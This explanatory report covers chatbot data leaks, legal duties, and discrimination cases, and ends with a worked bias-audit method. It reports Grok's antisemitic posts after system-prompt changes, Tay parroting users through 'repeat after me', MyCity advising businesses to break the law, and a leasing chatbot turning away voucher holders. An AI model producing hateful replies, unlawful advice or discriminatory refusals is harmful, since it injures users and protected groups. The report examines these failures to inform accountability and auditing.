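Each additional company that handles a conversation can leak it. In 2024, researchers found 346,381 files from the chatbot vendor WotNot in open cloud storage, including identity documents, CVs and medical records. WotNot reportedly had 3,000 business customers. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) calls the vendor "an extra link in the chain" between the public and the company that offers the chatbot.

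The headline figure in such cases is usually the amount of data an outsider could have reached. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the developer of Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to several language models, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. The researcher who found the fault could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, but according to 404 Media he extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users.

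Fowler, in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, recommends encrypting logs and giving them a deletion date. He writes that when he comes across encrypted files he moves on, because he cannot read them. Deletion is even safer, but companies need to keep logs for a while to find the chatbot's mistakes and to settle disputes like Moffatt's.

### What a chat log reveals

A chat log can reveal more about a customer than an order record, because people can type anything into a chat box, not just the details an order form asks for, and they often explain their circumstances when they want help. The furniture shop's order record contains a name, an address, a lamp and a price. The customer's chat about the same lamp might also say that she is returning it because she has left her husband, and that the courier should come to her sister's flat after six.

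These details are useful to a fraudster. A caller who knows that a customer's dishwasher broke on Tuesday and that a technician is coming on Friday can easily pass for the repair company and ask for a card number. Recordings also contain the customer's voice, which criminals may be able to clone. Fowler warns of both dangers but does not claim that either has happened to a Sears customer.

Exposed logs can also harm the company. Some of the Sears files showed parts of the chatbot's internal logic, which could help an attacker find ways around its restrictions. Other files linked transcripts to the matching recordings, and those links led Fowler to the additional databases.

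When a chatbot conversation leaks, a person cannot take back what a stranger has read about her marriage or health. Leaked order records can also cause harm, and those with payment details may be more useful for direct theft, but a bank can replace a card.

### McDonald's job applicants and the password 123456

Most McDonald's franchisees in the United States recruit through McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia asks applicants for their contact details and preferred shifts. Paradox.ai makes both the site and the chatbot. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site after seeing complaints on Reddit about Olivia's nonsensical replies. They describe what they found in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025).

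They first tried to manipulate Olivia with instructions, but this failed, apparently because the chatbot chose from prepared replies. Then they found a login link for Paradox.ai's staff, entered "123456" as both the username and the password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

That account alone gave them little, because the restaurant's employees were all Paradox.ai staff. So they applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how the site loaded their application. The browser requested a record from the server by number, roughly 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server sent them another applicant's name, email address, phone number and other details, along with a token for logging in as that person.

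The server had checked that they were logged in, but not that they were allowed to see this record. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. A shop makes the same mistake if it lets a language model request any customer's order, but no model was involved at McHire.

The often-repeated figure of 64 million applicants comes from these record numbers and may be too high. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) states that most of the chat records were not linked to a candidate and contained no personal information. Five of the seven records Carroll and Curry retrieved did contain personal information, but seven are too few to test the company's claim.

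According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's also said the effect was limited because Carroll and Curry had viewed only five records. That is the number of people whose data the researchers are known to have seen, and it is little guide to how many others were at risk.

Paradox.ai says that nobody except the researchers had used the test account since 2019. This is good evidence that no criminal had found the weak password. It is weaker evidence that nobody had exploited the fault involving record numbers, because Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have done so. Many restaurant managers presumably had both. In its statement, the company says that only the researchers viewed candidates' information, but not whether it checked what other account holders had requested.

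The company disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' message and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both faults. It accepted responsibility and acknowledged that its penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system to find weaknesses, had missed the faulty record requests.

Krebs on Security (2025) cast doubt on Paradox.ai's description of the password as an isolated lapse. In June 2025, malware stole hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox.ai administrator in Vietnam. The administrator had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large companies, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it required an additional login step. Krebs does not report that anyone used the passwords to take applicants' data, so the theft is evidence of poor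 security habits rather than of another leak.

Bondu, an AI toy maker, also had a login that did not restrict access. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could open children's conversations through the company's web portal.

### ChatGPT's cache fault in March 2023

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations. The system had requested the right customer's data but received someone else's, as OpenAI explained in detail a few days later.

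ChatGPT's servers kept copies of frequently used data in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database each time. The servers reached the cache through a shared pool of connections. A server sent a request over one connection, received the reply and returned the connection to the pool for the next request.

The fault appeared when a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. The reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it, even if that request came from a different user. Usually this caused an error. But if the leftover reply was the type of data requested, such as a list of conversation titles, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person.

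The bug was in redis-py, a free software library that many other companies use. It rarely mattered until OpenAI changed its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day and accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests.

OpenAI estimated that the bug may also have revealed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Another user could have seen a subscriber's name, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their card. But that user would have had to open the subscription page or a misdirected confirmation email during those hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else. OpenAI based the estimate on its own logs, which nobody outside the company could examine.

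OpenAI fixed the bug and notified the affected users. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check can catch faults that nobody has discovered yet.

### Stolen keys to connected services

Drift is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. Drift could then enter a visitor's details in Salesforce without an employee logging in each time. It did this with an access token, a string of characters that gives one program access to another.

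In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen Drift's tokens and used them to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers then searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems. The internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, said the attackers had taken the text of its customers' support requests. It warned that any password a customer had pasted into a request was no longer safe.

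This was a proven theft, unlike the exposure of open databases at Sears and 302.ai. The victims' databases had passwords, but the attackers did not need them because Salesforce accepted the tokens as genuine. The damage therefore depended on what each token allowed. A chat tool that only adds new enquiries doesn't need permission to export years of support requests.

Conversations can also leak from a company that runs the language model for a chatbot's operator. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident in November 2026. The incident exposed customer data and some conversations with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking program. Notion users would have had little reason to know that Fireworks existed.

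### Shared conversations in search results

Several general-purpose chatbots have a button for sharing a conversation. It creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. If the link appears somewhere public, or if the company lets search engines list such pages, strangers can find the conversation by searching for words in it.

In 2025, sharing features at three companies exposed users' chatbot conversations, with different amounts of warning. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it. OpenAI removed this option that summer after journalists found intimate conversations on Google. Meta's AI app had a public feed where some people posted personal questions, apparently without realising that everyone could read them. Forbes reported that Grok's share button made conversations available to search engines without notifying users, and that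 Google had listed hundreds of thousands of them.

Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* that chatbot conversations were exposed again in July 2026, when people found thousands of conversations with Claude through Google. Their contents ranged from crypto keys to medical records. Anthropic fixed the problem.

In these cases the software worked roughly as its designers intended, and the users had chosen to share something. But a button labelled "share" does not make clear whether a user is sending a link to a colleague or publishing a medical history. The Grok users have the strongest complaint because they received no warning. ChatGPT users had ticked a box, although some may have misunderstood it.

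Companies can tell search engines not to list shared pages, and Google can remove those it has already listed. Neither step deletes copies other people have made. A shop faces the same risk if its chatbot emails customers a link to their transcript and the link works without a login.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

Many websites contain trackers, small programs from other companies that measure how people use a page or help advertisers reach them. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trackers on 42 chatbot websites received people's conversations. Of these sites, 25 offered general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or legal help.

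The researchers created new accounts in May 2026, accepted all cookies and typed prepared questions. On the general-purpose sites, they asked about the weather and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. On the health sites, one question described anxiety and asked about medication. They recorded everything the browser sent to other companies and searched it for their own words and the site's title for the conversation. They then used a modified browser to find which program had read the text and which user action had triggered it.

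| What the sites sent to trackers | General-purpose (25) | Education, health and legal (17) | All (42) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| User's exact words | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Title and, separately or together, the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Title and email address to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Google received conversation data from more sites than most other companies did, and Meta received it from as many general-purpose sites as Google did. One legal site, AI Lawyer, sent the conversation title and the user's email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, which created TikTok.

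Trackers exposed conversations mostly because of the old web design practice of giving each page a descriptive title. Trackers normally read this title, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbot sites give each conversation its own page and use a summary of the user's question as the title, so the same tracker receives something like "Medication for anxiety". One site, You.com, put the whole question into the page's web address, which trackers also read. Another type of tracker records the visible page so that the operator can replay a visit, and it can capture the conversation itself.

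In an earlier, simpler test, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and found the same problem. Seventeen sent some information to at least one outside company, and three sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft's replay service. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifying number. The address may be enough to open a conversation that the user has shared. Private chat modes greatly reduced the tracking.

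Jazlan and colleagues asked one question per site, so they missed transfers that happen only when a user returns to an earlier conversation. Bekos and colleagues examined nine sites more closely and found that six sent data as soon as the user asked a question, and all nine sent data when the user switched between conversations.

The two audits also differ on particular sites. Jazlan and colleagues saw SeaArt send conversation text to Microsoft, but Bekos and colleagues do not list SeaArt among the sites that leaked. Sites change their trackers often, and ChatGPT and Grok removed theirs during the later study, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one site.

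Bekos and colleagues tested only free web versions, from one location in the eastern United States, and did not test what happens when a user refuses cookies. They could see what left the browser but not what Google or Meta did with it, so they showed that these companies could connect a conversation to a named person but could not establish whether any of them had done so.

Neither study covered the chat windows that shops and banks place on their own websites. These windows usually leave the page title unchanged, so the most common type of leak is less likely. A tracker that records the visible page could still capture the chat, unless the shop or bank has set the tracker to hide that text.

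### Duties to protect and report

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data with security that suits the risk. A company that discovers a breach must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to harm people. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A vendor that discovers a breach must alert the deployer promptly, because the deployer usually has to report it.

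Under these rules a breach includes unauthorised access to personal data, so a database that only a security researcher opened can still count. The company then has to judge the risk. If it kept no record of who opened the database, it has little basis for assuming that nobody else copied the conversations.

Every US state has its own breach notification law, but these laws usually cover only certain types of data, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. A leak of chat logs can therefore expose very private information without triggering them. This may be why Paradox.ai stressed that no Social Security numbers were exposed, although a list of people looking for work at McDonald's would be valuable to anyone running a fake-job scam.

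Trackers raise a different legal question, usually whether users agreed to them, because the operator installed them deliberately. Bekos and colleagues found advertising trackers collecting conversation titles on several sites that said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, over trackers that allegedly passed on their conversations.

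The law firm Berman Tabacco invites customers affected by the Sears leak to contact it. Firms do this to find clients, so the invitation does not show that anyone has sued. A lawsuit would be difficult because nobody has shown that the customers' data was misused, and American courts often dismiss claims based only on a fear of future harm.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The fine, the best-known penalty connected with a chatbot leak, no longer stands. The investigation followed the ChatGPT fault of March 2023 but went well beyond the leak. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users.

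The leak affected about 440 users in Italy. In *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, Gupta describes it as an unreported breach. OpenAI had contacted affected users and published its explanation, but notifying users does not replace reporting to the regulator.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court held that Italy's regulator had no authority to decide the case, but it did not clear OpenAI of the violations, according to PPC Land's account of the full reasoning, published on 28 May. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, wrongly said the court had overturned the substance of the regulator's decision.

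Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU has one lead national regulator, normally the one in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office at the time of the leak, but Ireland's regulator later became its lead authority. The Rome court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the leak or whether its security had been good enough. In July 2026, Gupta listed the amount owed as zero and noted that the Irish regulator was still examining the company.

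## Chatbots that turned people away or demeaned them

In the public cases of discrimination, some chatbots turned people away or misinformed them in ways that equality law forbids, and others insulted whole groups. A refusal can be illegal even when it is polite, but insults that a chatbot posts online are often legal, at least in the United States.

### How instructions and training produce these answers

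The simplest cause is a rule the deployer wrote. For example, a landlord may not want tenants who pay with government housing vouchers. In a rule-based chatbot, an employee can link the word "voucher" to a prepared reply, "We do not accept vouchers." With a language model, the same sentence can go into the system prompt, and the model will rephrase it politely for each applicant. In both cases the software works as intended, so a better model would not fix the problem.

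Lawyers call it disparate treatment when a landlord treats people differently because of a trait the law protects. Disparate impact occurs when a company applies the same rule to everybody but the rule harms a protected group more than others.

A rule meant to prevent wrong answers on a legally sensitive subject can also shut people out. Jinbo Chen, who founded a company that develops AI for apartment leasing, imagines a chatbot that answers a question about a balcony with photos and an application link. Ten minutes later, someone asks whether the same flat is accessible by wheelchair, and the chatbot replies that an employee will be in touch on Monday, by which time the flat is gone. Chen calls this disparate impact, but the chatbot in his example singles out questions about accessibility, so a court might well see disparate treatment.

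Another cause is the text that language models learn from, which contains slurs and stereotypes. A model can continue a hostile exchange in the same tone. Later training makes such replies less likely but does not always prevent them.

Even training text that isn't hostile can lead a model to give wrong answers. In much of the United States, landlords may legally refuse housing vouchers, so a model trained on text about the whole country may say they can, even when the user is in a city that forbids it.

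A change to the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once. If the operator adds an instruction to be blunt and match the user's tone, replies like those of blunt, angry people become more likely. The model itself has not changed, so removing the instruction usually restores its earlier behaviour.

Finally, users who send a chatbot abusive messages can get abusive replies, though this effect normally ends with the conversation. But if the system also learns from what people write, a small group can affect the replies that everyone else receives. Iruda's prejudiced remarks probably came instead from the private messages that its maker had collected before the launch.

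### Why refusing a housing voucher can be illegal

The Housing Choice Voucher Program, often called Section 8, is a federal scheme that helps people on low incomes rent from private landlords. It assists more than two million families, according to a lawsuit by the Equal Rights Center (2025), a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C. The tenant typically pays 30% of household income towards the rent, and the voucher covers the rest, up to a limit. A family with an income of $2,000 a month would pay $600 of a $1,500 rent, and the programme would pay the landlord the other $900.

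Families often wait years for a voucher and can lose it if they do not find a home in time. The usual limit is 60 days, according to Hay (2026) in *Major Landlord Accused Of Discriminating Against Section 8 Renters In Hawaiʻi*. Each time they are refused a flat, they also lose some of the time they have left to find another.

Federal law does not list voucher holders as a protected group, but some states and cities ban discrimination based on a tenant's "source of income", which makes refusing someone because of a voucher illegal in itself. Washington's law also prohibits landlords from saying they will refuse. Under such a rule, a single chatbot message can break the law even if the person never applies.

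Elsewhere, a voucher holder can try to show disparate impact under the federal Fair Housing Act. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) reports that Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, far more than their share of the population. A landlord there who bans vouchers therefore excludes mainly Black renters, even if the landlord never considers race.

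That alone does not decide a case, because the Act prohibits only an "unjustified" discriminatory effect. Landlords say voucher programmes have onerous rules that delay move-in, and a court would have to decide whether this justifies refusing every voucher holder.

The federal government is trying to weaken this second route. Rusovski (2026) reports in *Managing New Fair Housing Risks Of AI Leasing Agents* that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has proposed to rescind its disparate impact rule, and that civil rights groups filed objections in February 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general responded in September with guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so repealing HUD's rule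 would not by itself end private lawsuits.

### Open Communities against Harbor Group and PERQ

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent a flat at Northgate Crossing, an apartment complex near Chicago. Harbor Group Management ran the complex and used a leasing chatbot from the software firm PERQ. According to Open Communities (2024), a local fair housing organisation, the chatbot told her the landlord would not accept her voucher.

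She complained to Open Communities, which spent more than six months examining the chatbot's statements at over 100 of Harbor's properties. Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor, PERQ and several related companies in federal court on 25 September 2023. The complaint, quoted in The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023), alleges that the companies "intentionally employed" PERQ's system to communicate a "no Housing Choice Voucher/No Section 8 Policy".

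The alleged intent was to turn away people with vouchers. The claim of racial discrimination was based on the effect of doing so, because so many of those people would have been Black.

Open Communities says the chatbot turned people away "before they could even apply", although news reports often say it rejected applications. People turned away that early might not appear in Harbor's records of rejected applications, so the chatbot's log would be better evidence.

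The chatbot most likely turned voucher holders away because of a written rule. Open Communities describes it as "preprogrammed" and says that it detected voucher holders and then told them of a blanket ban. Open Communities also found the pattern "consistent and clear" in several states, whereas a language model answering without such a rule would probably have accepted vouchers some of the time. It is unclear from public accounts whether Harbor wrote the rule or PERQ supplied it as a standard reply.

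The parties settled in January 2024, so no court ruled on the claims. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* quotes the consent decree, which says that the defendants admit no wrongdoing and settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation". Chen later wrote that Harbor's chatbot "was found to" screen out voucher holders, but only the claimants had reported that it did.

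The companies made these commitments:

- Harbor will not deny housing to voucher holders "based solely on their source of income".
- For two years, Harbor will report voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states to Open Communities.
- PERQ will not provide any client with a chatbot that breaks the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher holders.
- Harbor and PERQ will work with Open Communities on suitable chatbot answers to questions about vouchers.

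Open Communities would also review Harbor's policies and train Harbor's employees across the country in fair housing. The parties kept any payment confidential. PERQ's promise may matter most, because it covers every landlord that buys the company's chatbot.

The word "solely" still allows Harbor to turn voucher holders away for other reasons. The Equal Rights Center's lawsuit, which concerns human staff at a different company, provides an example. A manager at one apartment building said the building would deny an applicant who failed its credit check even if the voucher covered the full rent. The organisation alleges that this breaks Washington's law, which protects voucher holders from rejection over credit problems that arose before they had a voucher. A chatbot could exclude the same people by quoting a credit rule, without mentioning vouchers. Harbor's reports to Open Communities were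 a partial safeguard, because they covered actual denials as well as the chatbot's wording.

### MyCity's unlawful advice

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. The Markup, an investigative outlet, asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, employer or shop owner might ask. Its March 2024 article, *Businesses are being told to break the law*, reported that many of the answers were wrong.

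| Question | MyCity's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Refusing them has been illegal since 2008, with a few exceptions |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | Shops have had to accept cash since 2020 |
| Do employers have to give notice of schedule changes? | No rule requires it | Fast-food and retail employers must give notice |

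Quartz quotes MyCity's reply to the first question as "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." MyCity told landlords they could turn these tenants away but did not do so itself, unlike the chatbot in the Harbor lawsuit. The tenant would never have seen the conversation. Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* reports the wrong answer on scheduling.

Following the other answers would have hurt people with little power to object, such as waiters and customers without a bank card, although these answers were not discriminatory in the same sense.

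MyCity's answer about tips gives the best clue to the cause. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces it in full. The chatbot explained that employers must report the tips their employees declare, then added, "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion", and linked to a city page on payroll and tip reporting. The conclusion does not follow from the rule, so the model probably guessed after the search found a page that did not answer the question.

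The wrong answer on vouchers may have come from the model's training text, since "no" would have been correct in many other places. This explanation is only plausible, because nobody has published the documents the model received with the question.

In The Markup's tests, the chatbot gave unlawful advice on several important subjects. The tests do not show how often it was wrong, because the reporters chose the questions instead of randomly sampling real ones. No tenant is publicly known to have lost a home because a landlord followed the advice.

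### The city's response and the end of MyCity

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that he promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the errors to those of early online maps, which improved with use. The comparison understates the problem because a landlord may never learn that the legal advice was wrong, whereas a driver soon notices a wrong turn.

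Some officials had been more cautious, at least in principle. At a panel earlier that month, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government". He also said the chatbot had already "garnered trust".

After the report, the city put a more prominent warning on the page, which called the chatbot a beta product and told people not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice". The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The model probably did not receive the warning text. The city could have put the same instruction in the system prompt, though that would not have corrected the answers.

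The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord does not make repairs, and it said no. The Markup asked twice in the same words and got two very different responses. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system at the time, but a language model's answers can also vary when nobody has changed it.

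The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving to help close a budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he put its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its running cost was unclear. By 4 February, almost two years after the first report, the city had taken the chatbot down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

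On 5 March 2026 a state appeals court struck down New York State's ban on refusing housing vouchers. It held that the ban violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by forcing landlords to accept government inspections, as Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source of Income Requirement* (2026) explains. New York's highest court reversed this decision on 23 November and upheld the ban. Brand (2026), in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*, notes that the case had also threatened New York City's own law. A chatbot that relied on a legal article from March would therefore give landlords dangerously outdated advice in December, even if it summarised the article perfectly.

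### Housing, hiring and lending cases since 2025

Rental software can turn voucher holders away without generating any text. Tenant Turner sells a platform for booking visits to rental homes. In 2024, fair housing groups alleged that the platform let landlords stop voucher holders from booking for themselves. The company pointed out that voucher holders could still contact the landlord directly, but other renters could book immediately. NFHA's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) reports that the company had removed the feature before the settlement in July 2026. The company paid $85,000 and admitted no wrongdoing.

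Human staff refuse voucher holders too. The Housing Rights Initiative, a non-profit, has accused Greystar, the largest American landlord, of 114 violations in six states and Washington, D.C. Its testers posed as renters and recorded the answers. Hay reports that when one tester asked about using a voucher for a market-rate flat in Hawaii, the employee told her she could try but "they've been denying those". Greystar says it trains its staff and expects them to obey the law.

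The Greystar complaint shows that replacing a chatbot with employees would not necessarily solve the problem. A chatbot can spread an illegal rule to every property at once, but it also leaves a written record, and the landlord can correct it everywhere with one change. It is also easier to test. Chen estimates that a fair housing group could put dozens of questions to a leasing chatbot in an afternoon.

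The best-known discrimination cases in hiring and lending concern software that scores or filters people, and no comparable public case appears to involve a chatbot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him, and in May 2025 a federal judge let age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a larger group. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after Massachusetts alleged that the company's automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

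A recruitment chatbot like McDonald's Olivia asks applicants about their preferred shifts, so an employer could easily set it to reject anyone who cannot work on Saturdays. That would turn away some observant Jews, and the employer might have to show why it could not accommodate them.

### Tay

The two best-known cases of chatbots insulting a group are Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025. Tay was an experiment in casual conversation, and Grok is a general-purpose assistant that also answers people publicly on the social network X. Neither was a customer-service chatbot, but they matter to a shop or a landlord because their failures came from instructions, input from strangers and updates, all of which a service chatbot also has.

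Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was meant to chat like a young American and to learn from the people it talked to. Within a day it had praised Hitler and insulted Jews, Black people and women, and Microsoft took it offline.

Some of Tay's worst posts were copied from users, who had discovered that it would post whatever they wrote after "repeat after me". Tay seems to have put other remarks together itself. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Microsoft never published enough detail to show how much of this came from learning and how much from copying.

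Microsoft executive Peter Lee apologised two days later. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but accepted that the company should have foreseen the attack. Microsoft had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, but that experience had not prepared it for Twitter.

A shop's chatbot today is unlikely to fail in quite this way, because its language model does not normally change with each conversation. The risk returns if the vendor trains the model on old chats without removing abuse, or gives the chatbot a memory shared between customers.

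### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok's text replies for a time and apologised on 12 July.

Reporters first suspected that the posts resulted from a line in the system prompt that xAI had recently published. The line was an instruction that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the day of the posts.

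xAI blamed other instructions. It said that an update late on 7 July had activated outdated code, which remained in use for 16 hours. The code added lines telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of a post, and that it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI said that it had identified the responsible lines by experiment, and that they made Grok follow the extremist views in a thread when it should have refused to answer.

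This fits how language models work, since an instruction to match the tone of preceding hateful posts makes a hateful reply more likely. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, similarly said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI's explanation is less convincing as a complete account. According to press reports, in one early post Grok added an antisemitic comment about a woman's surname when a user had only asked who she was in a screenshot. The instruction not to fear giving offence explains that reply better than the one about matching tone. xAI also went too far in saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The instructions did not mention Jews or Hitler, so the content must have come from the model's training or from posts in its input. xAI did not publish its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell whether another model would have responded similarly to the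 same instructions.

The July failure was also Grok's second of this kind in two months. In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company promised stricter reviews of prompt changes, but these did not stop the July update.

Officials responded mostly to insults to politicians. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians, including the prime minister. In the United States, members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk about the antisemitic posts. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

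A business that pays for access to Grok's model writes its own system prompt, so it would not have received the faulty lines from xAI's X account. But it could write similar ones by accident. For example, a furniture shop might tell its chatbot to "match the customer's tone and keep the conversation engaging". That instruction may well be harmless with most customers, but it could lead the chatbot to reply in kind to one who begins with a racist joke.

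## Measuring bias that single conversations do not show

Anyone who read Grok's posts, or the voucher refusals alleged in the Harbor lawsuit, could see what was wrong with them. But a chatbot can also treat groups unequally without writing anything objectionable. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot to waive a late fee, and it politely explains that the fee is correct. The answer is reasonable, and the customer cannot tell that the chatbot grants the same request more often to people with other names.

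Two customers who compare their answers cannot tell whether a chatbot is biased. A language model's answers vary anyway, so a fair chatbot could also refuse one of them a waiver and grant it to the other. Telling a biased chatbot from a fair one requires comparing refusal rates over hundreds or thousands of requests, and customers do not see those rates.

Bias is especially hard to notice when it affects few chats. If a customer's name led to a worse answer in 0.1% of chats, someone who used the chatbot once a week would get one about every 19 years. A tester who tried 1,000 chats would have a 37% chance of finding none. But over ten million chats, the chatbot would give 10,000 worse answers.

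### How a paired-prompt audit works

A paired-prompt audit sends the same request many times, changes only a sign of identity, and compares the answers. The method comes from studies of human employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious CVs. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

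The auditor first chooses a request that real customers make and whose answer matters to them, such as a refund or a fee waiver.

Next, the auditor varies the detail that signals identity, such as a name or dialect. Each group needs several names, because any one name may have associations of its own. Other clues in the text have to match the name. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), for example, describes changing "sir" to "ma'am" in call transcripts. In a dialect audit, the auditor rewrites the question in the grammar of another dialect and checks that the meaning is the same.

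The auditor then sends each version repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. If swapping names changed 8% of that agent's decisions, the names might have had no effect.

Yes-or-no answers and sums of money are easy to score. For longer answers, people or another language model have to judge which is better, preferably without knowing which name was in the prompt.

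Finally, the auditor tests whether the difference could be due to chance. An audit with many comparisons needs a stricter threshold, because at the usual 5% level about one comparison in twenty looks significant even if the chatbot is fair.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends a bank's chatbot the same fee-waiver request 1,000 times under each of two sets of names. The chatbot offers a waiver in 62% of requests under the first set and 55% under the second.

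The difference is 7 percentage points. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points

The true difference for this request probably lies between 2.7 and 11.3 points. A fair chatbot would produce a gap of 7 points or more in about 0.15% of such audits. With 100 requests for each set, the margin of error would be 13.6 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

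The ratio between the rates is 55 ÷ 62, or 0.89. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" from employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so this chatbot would pass. But the ratio depends on what the auditor counts, since the second group's refusal rate, 45%, is 18% higher than the first group's 38%. The same 7-point gap between rates of 10% and 3% would give a ratio of 0.30, so an auditor should report both the difference and the ratio.

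The margin of error covers only chance variation in the answers to this one request. The chatbot might favour the other group in answers about refunds or complaints.

### The 2024 studies of names and dialect

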